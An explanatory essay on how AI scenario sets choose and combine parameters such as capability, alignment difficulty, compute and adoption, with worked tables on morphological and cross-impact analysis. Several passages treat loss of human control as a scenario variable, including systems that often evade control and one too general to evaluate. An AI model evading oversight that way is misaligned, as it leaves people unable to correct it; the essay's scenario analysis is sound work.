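# Which variables shape AI futures, and how strong is the evidence for their assumed values?

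## What is a parameter of an AI future?

A parameter of an AI future is a feature of the world that can vary, making one possible future of artificial intelligence (AI) different from another. Examples include the speed at which AI systems improve and the willingness of rival states to agree on rules for them. A parameter's value is the setting an author chooses for it, such as "the computing power behind the largest AI models grows threefold a year" or "two countries lead the field". A scenario is a combination of values that could all be true at once, which authors usually present as a story. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios because they must make decisions about AI now, and the results of those decisions depend on things nobody yet knows.

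Writers use several terms for a parameter of an AI future, including "strategic parameter", "driver", "dimension" and "variable". "Critical uncertainty" usually means a parameter that someone judges both very important and very uncertain. Engineers use "parameters" in an unrelated sense, for the numbers inside an AI model that are learned from data and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, explains this sense in its glossary.

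### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecaster says how likely an event is, or when it will happen, and the forecast can later be checked against events. A scenario writer claims only that certain things could happen together, and that someone should know what to do if they did. Even if a scenario fixed just six parameters, each independent and with a 50% chance of taking the chosen value, the whole combination would have a probability of 1 in 64. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true, so a detailed scenario is a poor forecast even when every value looks sensible.

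Some authors assign probabilities to their scenarios, and others don't. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek gave each of his three scenarios a greater than 10 percent chance, but said he was highly uncertain. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, which are meant for ministries to test their policies against. The office expects the real future to mix elements of all five.

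Scenarios can still help forecasters choose their questions. If a policy does well in every scenario, nobody has to know which one will come true. More often, it does well in some and badly in others, and then it is worth forecasting how likely the ones where it does badly are.

GO-Science and Korinek disagree about how far evidence can help. GO-Science holds that more data and calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty of this kind. Korinek wants policymakers to watch test results, investment, adoption and labour-market figures, and to revise the probabilities of his scenarios as new data arrive. Korinek's position seems better for parameters that can be tracked with data, such as investment, while GO-Science's is easier to defend for parameters such as how two rival governments will behave in 2030.

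### A scenario as a list of values

GO-Science scored each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on six parameters, which makes their assumed values explicit. Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows after 2028, scores 1 for capability, 3 for distribution and access to models, 4 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for labour displacement and 3 for global cooperation. Changing any of these scores would create a different scenario. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing the scale. A 1 for capability is the lowest outcome that GO-Science finds plausible for 2030, and systems at that level are still substantially more capable than those of 2026.

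A list of values also leaves out causes. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, another of the five, both have a 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, progress slows because of limited computing power, the limits of current model designs and a shortage of good data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers short of computing power. A planner should expect different developments afterwards, because supply can recover when a conflict ends, whereas a design limit may last for years until a single discovery removes it, a possibility that GO-Science raises in its outlook for Slow Burn.

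### Technical, deployment and governance parameters

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, uses a stricter definition. Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, defines strategic parameters as the facts about the world that largely determine what kind of problem the governance of advanced AI poses, and which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial. A feature therefore counts only if it bears on what someone ought to do. For example, two futures might differ in which of two similar American companies leads in 2030, but that difference would not count if it changed no policy. Maas also sees different views of the parameters as the cruxes underlying rival plans. A crux is a question whose answer would change which forecast or strategy a person accepts.

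Maas sorts the parameters into three groups. Technical parameters concern what developers will build, when they will build it, why it might be dangerous and how hard it will be to align. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses chess to explain the difficulty in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, although a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. People overseeing a system more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position.

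The "when" usually refers to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Korinek defines as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human being can. Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a companion survey, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including one that only requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. So two people who both say "AGI by 2035" may be giving values to different parameters.

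Several technical parameters are quantities of computation, or "compute". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is the process in which it learns from data. Inference compute is the number used to run the trained model to produce answers. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety Report. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many.

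Algorithmic efficiency describes how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. Its gains multiply with growth in compute. If training compute tripled in a year while better methods halved the compute needed for a given result, the new model would match one trained by the old methods on six times the original compute. AI R&D automation is the extent to which AI systems do the work of AI research and development. A high level of automation can raise the other technical parameters, and Bengio and colleagues list it as one way progress before 2030 could accelerate dramatically.

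Deployment parameters concern who will develop advanced AI and how they will use it. Maas includes the size and location of the research field, its key inputs and the supply chain. Compute is therefore partly a deployment parameter, because it matters who owns the chips as well as how many operations a model needs, which is a technical parameter. Many claims in this group are about frontier models. In its 2023 research, GO-Science used the British government's definition, a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. That standard changes whenever somebody releases a better model. Others use a threshold of training compute, for instance 10^26 FLOP, but a fixed number goes out of date. Maas recounts that American export controls in the 1990s first counted a computer as high-performance from 195 million operations a second, and that officials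 had to update the threshold six times within a decade. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the learned numbers inside it, anyone can download and run. Publishing weights is hard to undo because nobody can recall the copies.

Governance parameters concern how, when and why intervention is likely to work. Maas includes public trust in developers, the law that already applies to AI, barriers to effective rules, and the effects AI may have on the tools of law and government.

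### Scales, facts and levers

The date of AGI is a continuous parameter because it can fall at any point in time. The technical route to AGI is a discrete parameter because the options do not lie along a scale. Maas distinguishes at least 11 proposed routes, including scaling up present methods and simulating a human brain.

Authors often divide a continuous parameter into a few levels, which loses information. Anthropic, for example, describes the difficulty of alignment as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, then splits it into three levels. At the optimistic level, existing safety methods already largely suffice. At the intermediate level, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. At the pessimistic level, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. The intermediate level is very wide.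 Anthropic itself separates medium-easy cases, in which refining present methods would bring plenty of progress, from medium-hard ones, in which the most promising approach would be learning to understand a model's inner workings.

Parameters also differ in how far anyone can change them. If no system can be generally intelligent without pursuing goals of its own, no law could change that. Whether an international safety standard exists, by contrast, depends entirely on people's decisions. Alignment difficulty falls somewhere between, because people cannot change how hard the underlying problem is, but the amount of research they have done on it by a given year depends on money and will.

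Whether a variable counts as a parameter also depends on who is planning. Maas uses the word "lever" for a tool with which a key actor can shape the outcome, a strategic parameter or another actor's choices. A company that trains a leading model can decide whether to publish the weights, but a British ministry must mostly take that decision as given. The ministry must also take American export controls on chips as given, although they are a lever for the US government. People who write scenarios for one actor do well to keep that actor's levers off the list of parameters, because otherwise the scenario already contains the policy they want to test. GO-Science therefore left out any intervention by the UK government, so the harms in its scenarios are those that might occur if the government did nothing.

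### Nine futures from two parameters

Korinek's three scenarios are values of one parameter, and Anthropic's three levels are values of another. Combining them gives nine cases, few enough to work through by hand.

In Korinek's business-as-usual scenario, AI automates a range of cognitive tasks and displaced workers move into new jobs that are on average more productive. Counting from December 2023, AI reaches AGI in 20 years in his baseline scenario and in five years, by the end of 2028, in his aggressive scenario. The two AGI scenarios differ in timing, but both assume that the brain's abilities are finite and machines can catch up with them. Business as usual rests on a different theory of human abilities, in which their complexity has no upper limit, so people always have harder work to move to.

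Some invented numbers show how the date of AGI and the difficulty of alignment interact. Suppose that safe AGI is worth one unit for every year the world has it within the next 30 years. It is then worth 25 units if it arrives in five years, 10 if it arrives in 20 and none under business as usual. If control is lost, the gain from safe AGI is lost too, and the outcome counts as −100 units. The chance of losing control is zero at the optimistic level of alignment difficulty and 100 percent at the pessimistic level. At the intermediate level safety research needs time, so the chance is 30 percent if AGI arrives in five years and 2 percent if it arrives in 20. The expected value at the intermediate level is therefore 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 100 = −12.5 for AGI in five years and 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 for AGI in 20 years.

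| Alignment difficulty | Business as usual | AGI in 20 years | AGI in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0 | 10: a long wait for something already safe | 25: the benefits come early |
| Intermediate | 0 | 7.8: research mostly finishes in time | −12.5: research often comes too late |
| Pessimistic | 0 | −100: time does not help | −100: time does not help |

The best time for AGI to arrive is in five years at the optimistic level, in 20 years at the intermediate level, and never at the pessimistic level. If the two parameters did not interact, bringing AGI forward from 20 years to five would have the same effect in every row. Instead, it adds 15 units in the optimistic row and subtracts 20.3 in the intermediate one. Whether faster AI is better therefore depends on how hard alignment is.

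Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether AGI should arrive in five years or in 20. If they divide all their probability between the intermediate and optimistic rows, someone who gives the intermediate row less than about 42 percent should prefer five years, and someone who gives it more should prefer 20. Alignment difficulty is a crux between them, and it may be slow to resolve. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic futures might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence about which row the world is in.

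The optimistic row makes speed look better than it should, because loss of control is the only harm in the table. In the economic model behind Korinek's scenarios, which he built with Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then plummet as the economy approaches AGI. A government with five years to replace people's wage income would have a harder task than one with 20. If the extra disruption did more than 15 units of harm, 20 years would be the better date in the optimistic row too. The amount of harm depends on how quickly institutions can adapt, a governance parameter that the table omits.

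Anthropic's pessimistic level is about systems broadly more capable than people, which business as usual never produces. For this purpose, the three cells in the business-as-usual column are therefore one future, and the grid holds seven distinct futures instead of nine. Dependencies like this help as the list of parameters grows, because each further parameter with three values triples the number of combinations. Five such parameters give 243 combinations, far too many to think through one story at a time.

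## Which variables do published AI scenarios use?

Published AI scenarios use between five and 14 parameters and are written for quite different readers. The British government has two sets, both from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). The first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials wrote in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, uses five critical uncertainties. The second, published in June 2026, uses six, and GO-Science hopes that every department will plan from it. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses nine and is written mainly for policymakers.

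Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used 14 variables in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. All three worked at the National Intelligence University in the United States and were interested in international security. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge used six variables in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), which has the much narrower aim of finding out whether competition law would still work as AI develops. The version on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal debate, justifies using several scenarios on the grounds that experts agree so little about AI's path.

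Two other works list disagreements between experts, which overlap with scenario parameters but serve a different purpose. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) names three disagreements behind rival forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the hypotheses in debates about catastrophic risk from AI, using software that can attach probabilities to them.

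| Work | Parameters or cruxes | Form of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; geopolitical context | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| GO-Science, 2026 set | Capability; distribution and model access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation | Scores from 1 to 5, with a description of each end |
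| CFG | Economically useful agents; automated AI R&D; guardrails against misuse; scalable alignment; narrow US lead over China; clear front-runner; powerful open-weight models; escalating US–China rivalry; multilateral safety agreement | Yes or no |
| Kilian and colleagues | Capability and generality; transition; diffusion; timeframe; accelerants; paradigm; race dynamics; dominant risk class; technical safety risk; AI safety; actor; region; international governance; AI safety governance | Three or four described conditions each |
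| CSER | Capability; speed of development; key inputs; technical architectures; number of actors; nature and relationship of actors | Several scenarios for each |
| Sarma and colleagues | Capability; diffusion; takeoff | Rival answers to a question |
| *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* | Paths to high-level machine intelligence; how its abilities advance; goals that arise in training; effect of safety research; ways of failing or losing control | Hypotheses, optionally with probabilities |

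Two of the published counts do not match what the papers list. CFG says that it began with 25 parameters and lists them all, but its list has 22: the nine core parameters, ten factors that it calls upstream and three that it calls downstream. It does not account for the other three. Kilian and colleagues say that their 14 dimensions have 47 possible conditions, but their definitions add up to 46. Their total of 15,116,544 combinations also implies 46 conditions, because it matches four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three.

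### The same word for different things

Capability is on all seven lists. The two British sets also have parameters for safety and for relations between states, as do CFG's and Kilian's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors know each other's work. CFG took the publication of the first British set as support for its own method. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, advised CFG and gave feedback to Sarma and colleagues, who also thank Kilian.

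The same heading can also mean different things in different lists. Sarma and colleagues use "diffusion" for how quickly AGI-level systems would transform the economy and society once they existed. Kilian and colleagues use it for who holds the systems: anyone with an internet connection, several leading companies in several countries, or a single laboratory or government programme. GO-Science would call the first variable "adoption" and the second "distribution". Merging the lists by heading would therefore combine two unrelated variables and miss their matches in GO-Science's list.

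Almost every list classifies takeoff, the speed at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, differently. Sarma and colleagues make it one of their three cruxes. Kilian and colleagues make it a dimension called transition, with values from decades to minutes. GO-Science treats it as the top of the capability scale. CFG lists a sudden takeoff, from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, as an upstream factor, on the grounds that it would mostly raise the chance of misalignment. That seems too narrow, because a developer that made such a jump would probably also become a clear front-runner, and governments would have no time to negotiate a treaty. A sudden takeoff would therefore affect at least three of CFG's core parameters.

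Even the definition of takeoff varies. As Sarma and colleagues explain, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If a company made very rapid progress and kept its systems to itself, takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure but not yet detectable by Christiano's.

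Scenarios also differ in whether they treat safety as one variable or two. GO-Science's security axis combines whether AI systems stay under human control with how much harm malicious people do with them. CFG separates these into scalable alignment and guardrails against misuse. Kilian and colleagues define one of their conditions as a world where alignment is under control but cyber-attacks and disinformation increase. A single security score cannot describe that world, because the same score could also mean that systems are out of human control but few people misuse them. The two problems call for different policies, so CFG's division is more useful here.

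### Is computing power a parameter of its own?

In 2023 the Government Office for Science grouped constraints with ownership and access. In 2026 it moved constraints to the capability axis, saying they correlated more directly with capability. That axis now includes whether shortages of compute, data or better algorithms will hold back progress, so a planner using the 2026 variables cannot vary compute while keeping capability the same.

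In GO-Science's Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved in most work partly because compute is limited. In its Open Frontier scenario, businesses choose open-weight models partly because compute limits the use of proprietary ones. Compute therefore affects adoption and distribution in these scenarios, as well as capability. GO-Science also acknowledges that the compute, data, energy and infrastructure needed for widespread use could be a significant constraint in many futures.

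CFG leaves compute off its core list for a different reason. Its core parameters were meant to be as independent of each other as possible, so it removed upstream factors, which influence the future through a core parameter, and downstream factors, which mostly follow from the core parameters. Chip supply is upstream because a shortage slows the growth of training runs and makes automated AI R&D less likely. Once a scenario specifies whether AI R&D has been automated, chip supply should add little information.

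That argument works only if chips affect AI futures in one way. CFG's entry on a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes AI chips, describes several. An invasion or blockade could slow the growth of compute, set off a global economic crisis and make an American–Chinese arms race more likely. It would therefore push towards rivalry without automated AI R&D, a combination that CFG discards as unrealistic when it narrows its scenarios. A planner who began with the nine core parameters would miss this possibility.

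Compute reappears in CFG's appendix, where each group of scenarios has its own starting growth rate for the compute used in the largest training run: 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, where progress stalls, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Growth then slows over time, most sharply in Plateau. CFG chose these rates to match stories it had already written, so they don't determine what happens in the scenarios. CFG also warns that compute and capability are not directly correlated, because capability also depends on better algorithms, the choice of data and a developer's priorities. GO-Science combined compute and capability on the assumption that they are directly correlated.

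Compute gets even less attention in the other lists, except CSER's. Kilian and colleagues mention it only as "compute overhang", in which a new algorithm suddenly gets far more out of existing machines. CSER has a separate variable for "key inputs", which makes sense for a study of competition law because a company that controls a scarce input can shut out its rivals.

### Adoption and jobs

CFG and GO-Science disagree more sharply about adoption. GO-Science makes it a main axis, while CFG treats it as a result of other variables, because the number of users depends on how capable the systems are, who develops them, whether their guardrails work and how hard developers compete. CFG also sees job loss as largely a result of how autonomous AI systems become, which its parameter for automated AI R&D partly captures.

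GO-Science partly accepts this. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, since more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. But adoption is 1 in Slow Burn and about 3 in Open Frontier, although both have the same capability score. CFG could explain part of this difference through the developer landscape, because Open Frontier has cheap open-weight models and many competing suppliers. However, GO-Science attributes the low adoption in Slow Burn not only to unreliable systems but also to public opposition, legal liability and organisations that adapt slowly. None of CFG's nine parameters covers the public, the courts or the management of ordinary firms.

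CFG and GO-Science disagree about whether adoption needs its own variable, and the answer depends on RAND's diffusion crux. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects very capable systems to overcome the usual obstacles to adoption themselves, by learning on the job and fitting into each organisation. If that camp is right, adoption follows from capability and CFG can leave it out. The other camp expects regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of firms to delay adoption however good the technology is. Electricity, an example that Sarma and colleagues cite, brought no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction. The second view is the safer basis for scenarios that end in 2030, most of which stop short of superintelligence, so GO-Science is right to keep adoption as an axis.

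CFG's measure of adoption also makes adoption look less important than it is. CFG defines quick uptake as more than a billion people using AI every week. According to GO-Science, ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so nearly every plausible future passes CFG's threshold, and the measure barely distinguishes between them. GO-Science's axis instead covers how deeply organisations build AI into their work and how much autonomy they allow it, both of which are still uncertain.

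In the 2026 set, GO-Science responded to peer reviewers' comments by making labour displacement a separate uncertainty from adoption, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. The 2023 set did not separate the two. "AI Disrupts the Workforce", in which automation causes a public backlash, and "AI 'Wild West'", which is mainly about a flood of different systems and malicious tools, both scored 3 for use, so the score did not distinguish the future with the labour crisis from the other.

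GO-Science uses two axes, which distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. AI is about equally capable in both scenarios and businesses use it heavily, but many new jobs appear in Augmented Growth, while many office workers lose their jobs in Transformation Economy. CFG's list would not distinguish these futures by what happens to workers, because its parameter for useful agents concerns what AI can do, and its parameter for automated R&D covers the ability to automate R&D even if nobody deploys it.

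### Thresholds and verbal scales

CFG gives nearly every parameter a test that a future either passes or fails. GO-Science describes the two ends of each scale and leaves the scores of 2, 3 and 4 to judgement.

| Subject | CFG's test | GO-Science's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Anyone can obtain the weights of at least one model trained beyond 10^27 FLOP | 1: closed systems far outperform open ones. 5: the two are similarly capable |
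| International agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding framework restricting AI development above some threshold | 1: rivalry brings fragmentation and conflict. 5: competition persists, but nations agree on shared standards |
| Control | Someone knows a method that robustly gives AI its developer's goals, even where people can no longer judge its work | 1: systems often evade control. 5: systems act as intended and people can understand their reasoning |
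| Jobs | AI adds at least five percentage points to US unemployment | 1: AI mainly complements workers. 5: AI mainly replaces them |

CFG's test for open models is the easiest to check, but it will become outdated quickly because it uses a fixed threshold of training compute, 10^27 FLOP. CFG takes xAI's Grok 3 as the largest training run completed in 2024, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a little under half the threshold. Even at CFG's slowest starting growth rate, the largest run would pass the threshold within a year. CFG also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that runs of up to 10^29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030. An open model at the threshold could then have used a hundredth of the leading model's training compute, and might no longer deserve to be called "powerful". GO-Science's comparison between open and closed models stays meaningful as both improve, but two analysts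 could easily disagree about whether to score a given gap as 3 or 4.

The two sets cover different ranges of international agreement. The best case on GO-Science's scale, a score of 5, is a set of shared standards, with strategic competition and militarisation continuing. CFG's agreement goes further and would legally restrict who may develop the most advanced models, or ban them altogether. The difference may be partly because GO-Science scores outcomes for 2030, while some of CFG's scenarios run to 2032. A policymaker who tested a plan only against GO-Science's scenarios would not learn how it performs under an agreement like CFG's.

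Some of CFG's tests are precise but poorly designed. Under its yes-or-no format, an agreement among 19 countries counts as no agreement, and a US lead over China of 11 months counts as a different world from a lead of 13. CFG defines a narrow US lead as less than one year, which literally includes cases where China is ahead. Elsewhere in its method, it describes the same parameter as a US lead of at least a year. Other tests are exact but hard to apply. For example, guardrails fail if misuse changes election outcomes by more than 3 percent, among other limits, but it would be hard to isolate AI's share of a swing in votes. To confirm that an alignment method works on systems whose output people cannot judge, an observer would already need to have solved much of the problem.

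Automated AI R&D falls between these cases. Its threshold is met when AI could speed up the whole research process at least threefold. CFG tracks progress with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, on which a score of 1 equals a strong reference solution. CFG's starting point is a best score of 0.75 in 2024. It doesn't say which score corresponds to a threefold speed-up, so RE-Bench can show progress towards the threshold but not when AI has crossed it.

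Kilian and colleagues describe their conditions in more detail than GO-Science, but some of those conditions overlap. Their shortest timeframe puts high-level machine intelligence before 2040 and the next puts it between 2035 and 2070, so a system that arrived in 2037 would satisfy both. Their AGI condition includes a system's ability to improve itself to superintelligence, which is also how they define a fast transition, so their 14 dimensions give fewer than 14 separate choices.

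### What the lists leave out

No scenario set has a separate parameter for public opinion, so planners cannot vary it directly. CFG and GO-Science still expect that the public could change the course of AI. CFG considered a backlash in which more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress, but classed it as upstream because it would act through a halt to scaling or a treaty. GO-Science discusses trust under adoption and says it could be one of the most important influences on adoption.

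Investment is also missing, unless CSER's key inputs include it. Yet GO-Science puts a market correction in 2028 into both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and CFG says that its compute figures depend heavily on continued exponential growth in spending. CFG's upstream list includes a global recession and poor information security, although the theft of a model's weights could change two core parameters at once by creating a powerful open model and narrowing the American lead.

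Effects on people's lives outside work get little space. GO-Science says its uncertainties do not explicitly focus on social effects, and suggests that policymakers add loneliness, inequality, education and job quality where these matter to them.

The purpose of each set explains much of its choice of variables. CSER counts companies and looks at their relationships because competition law deals with market power. Kilian and colleagues ask which region and what kind of actor will develop advanced AI first, as intelligence analysts would. Sarma and colleagues include no governance crux because they want to explain why forecasters disagree about dates. GO-Science needs a jobs axis because its readers include the departments that deal with unemployment.

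Knowing a scenario's purpose doesn't tell us whether adoption follows from capability, or whether chip supply matters only through its effect on AI research. CFG included job loss in its first list because it considered it relevant to decisions, then dropped it because of a belief about cause and effect. If that belief is wrong, CFG's nine parameters leave out something its readers need.

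## How are many variables reduced to a few scenarios?

The number of possible scenarios is the product of the number of values each parameter can take. CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters give 2^9 = 512 combinations. In Hua and Belfield's CSER study of competition law, five of the variables give 486, because four have three values and one has six. The 14 dimensions that Kilian and colleagues use give 15,116,544, which would take almost 29 years to review at one minute each.

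Hua and Belfield avoided assessing every combination by asking how competition law would fare under each variable separately. That takes 18 judgements instead of 486, but it cannot reveal interactions like the one between the date of AGI and the difficulty of alignment. Authors who care about interactions have to remove variables or combinations, and most do both.

### Choosing the axes

Scenario builders often start by ranking candidate factors by importance and uncertainty. They drop the unimportant factors, include the important but fairly certain ones in every scenario, and treat the rest as critical uncertainties. The Government Office for Science included four trends in all of its 2023 scenarios: frontier models would keep improving for a few years, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and online services would keep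 adding machine learning. Through desk research and workshops, the office also listed 27 uncertainties, which it grouped into five broader ones.

Grouping narrower uncertainties into one axis already removes some futures, because it fixes which uncertainties move together. The 2023 axis for ownership, access and constraints ran from control by big companies with scarce chips and data to open-source models with plentiful chips and data. Open models in a world short of chips fit neither end, yet that is the situation in Open Frontier, one of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios. A consistency test on the 2023 axes could not have assessed this future, because the axes did not include it.

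The best-known way to go further is to keep only two parameters. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the usual workshop, in which experts often choose the two drivers they consider most uncertain and combine them into four scenario themes. Its example simplifies the oil company Shell's 1972 planning exercise and adds events modelled on the 1973 oil embargo. The two drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether the Middle East goes to war. A united cartel and a war lead to an embargo, while a split cartel and peace lead to continued growth. The example does not explore the other two combinations, on the grounds that an analyst would find them less insightful. Shell's "surprise-free" scenario at the time projected one of these, a united cartel and peace.

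Much of the appeal of a two-by-two grid is that it is easy to keep in mind. But five two-valued parameters give ten possible pairs of axes, and each cell of the chosen grid covers eight of the 32 combinations. If a planner picks capability and global cooperation, one cell holds every future with high capability and low cooperation, whether the systems are safe or unsafe, open or closed, widely used or not. Whoever writes the scenario for that cell must also choose values for the other three parameters, and the method doesn't require a reason for those choices.

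### Checking combinations in pairs

Morphological analysis can handle more parameters. The analyst lists the possible values of each parameter, judges whether each pair of values from different parameters could hold together, and discards every combination containing a pair that could not. This saves work when there are many parameters, because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Nine yes-or-no parameters need 144 pairwise judgements to screen 512 combinations, and the 46 conditions that Kilian and colleagues define would need 981 to screen 15 million. Small sets bring no saving, since five yes-or-no parameters need 40 judgements to screen 32 combinations.

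Four parameters from CFG's list can illustrate the method: automated AI R&D, an arms race between the United States and China, a binding international agreement, and powerful open-weight models. Each is either present or absent, which gives 16 combinations and 24 pairs of values. In this example, the analyst rules out three pairs. The first exclusion rests on CFG's judgement that governments would not start an arms race unless AI could automate its own research. The other two rest on assumptions invented for the example, that countries in an arms race would not be bound by an agreement and that an agreement would prevent anyone from publishing powerful weights.

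| | Race | No race | Agreement | No agreement | Open models | No open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok |
| No automated R&D | out | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok |
| Race | – | – | out | ok | ok | ok |
| No race | – | – | ok | ok | ok | ok |
| Agreement | – | – | – | – | out | ok |
| No agreement | – | – | – | – | ok | ok |

Eight of the 16 combinations survive:

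| | Neither agreement nor open models | Open models only | Agreement only | Agreement and open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated R&D, no race | kept | kept | kept | out |
| Automated R&D, no race | kept | kept | kept | out |
| Automated R&D and race | kept | kept | out | out |
| Race without automated R&D | out | out | out | out |

Three of the 24 judgements removed half the futures, and each of the three is open to dispute. For example, if a blockade of Taiwan could start an arms race without automated R&D, one cell of the matrix would change from "out" to "ok", and ten futures would remain instead of eight. Someone who saw only the final list could not tell that two futures depended on that cell.

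### Adding the strength of influences

A consistency matrix records whether two values can coexist. Cross-impact balance analysis also records how strongly each value pushes the others, and in which direction. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, use it for Germany's energy transition. Experts score the influence of each value of one parameter on each value of another, from −3 for a strong hindrance to +3 for strong support. The impact score of value l of parameter j in scenario z is then

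θ(j, l) = Σ C(i → j)(z_i, l), summed over every parameter i other than j,

where z_i is the value of parameter i in that scenario and C is the table of experts' scores. A scenario is consistent if every parameter has the value with the highest impact score. Ties are allowed.

The invented scores below cover three of the four parameters. Each number is the push towards "yes" for that column's parameter, and the push towards "no" is the same number with the opposite sign.

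| If the scenario has | Automated R&D | Race | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D | – | +2 | +1 |
| No automated R&D | – | −2 | 0 |
| Race | +1 | – | −3 |
| No race | 0 | – | +1 |
| Agreement | −2 | −3 | – |
| No agreement | +1 | +1 | – |

The scenario with automated R&D, a race and no agreement is consistent because each of its values scores higher than the alternative. Automated R&D gets +1 from the race and +1 from the lack of an agreement, a total of +2. The race gets +2 and +1 from the other two values, a total of +3. An agreement would get +1 from automated R&D and −3 from the race, a total of −2, so "no agreement" scores higher. The only other consistent scenario has an agreement, no race and no automated R&D.

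The pairwise matrix would have allowed five combinations of these three parameters, including automated R&D with neither a race nor an agreement. Cross-impact balance rejects that combination because the push towards a race is +3, so it could occur but would not last. Changing a single score can also change the results. If an agreement licensed automated research instead of suppressing it, the −2 would become 0, and automated R&D with an agreement and no race would be a third consistent scenario.

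Ross and Ross deal with this sensitivity by attaching a confidence level to every score. They redraw the scores at random many times, with a standard deviation of 0.2 where confidence is highest and 1.5 where it is lowest, add further random shocks, and count how often a scenario stays consistent. This tests whether a result holds up under the experts' stated doubts, but not whether the experts are right. A single language model played all five experts, and the preprint is not peer-reviewed. The method also needs many scores, 1,890 for their 15 parameters with three values each.

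A more basic limitation, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, is that morphological analysis and cross-impact balance both produce an end state instead of a sequence of events. The standard cross-impact balance procedure does work in steps. At each step it moves every parameter of an inconsistent scenario to its highest-scoring value at once, and it stops when nothing changes or a cycle appears. But these steps are a way of searching for stable combinations, and they don't represent the order in which events would happen. In the example, starting from automated R&D alone, the next step has an arms race and a binding agreement together, a combination that the pairwise matrix excluded.

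Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that searches through chains of events instead. It started from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, allowed up to five events, and produced a set of scenarios in which five of the 15 pairs of countries go to war. By January 2026, three of those pairs had gone to war and none of the other ten had. Most scenario methods are never tested this well, but the program's rules were written after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced them.

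### The British scenarios: from 32 to 13 to five

The AI scenario sets from the British government, CFG, and Kilian and colleagues all used some form of morphological analysis, and none used cross-impact balance. They differ mainly in who made the judgements and how much of the reasoning is public.

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for its 2023 scenarios. It chose two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of its five critical uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It called this approach an "unrealistically binary simplification" but thought it was necessary to reach a manageable number. Officials then tested each outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted on these, and the office kept five that it considered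 sufficiently diverse and interesting.

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release highly capable open-source models that cause harm through misuse and accidents. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, technology firms control capable but narrow systems. In AI "Wild West", there are many moderately capable systems, controlled by many different actors. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In AI Disappoints, progress is slow and investors look elsewhere.

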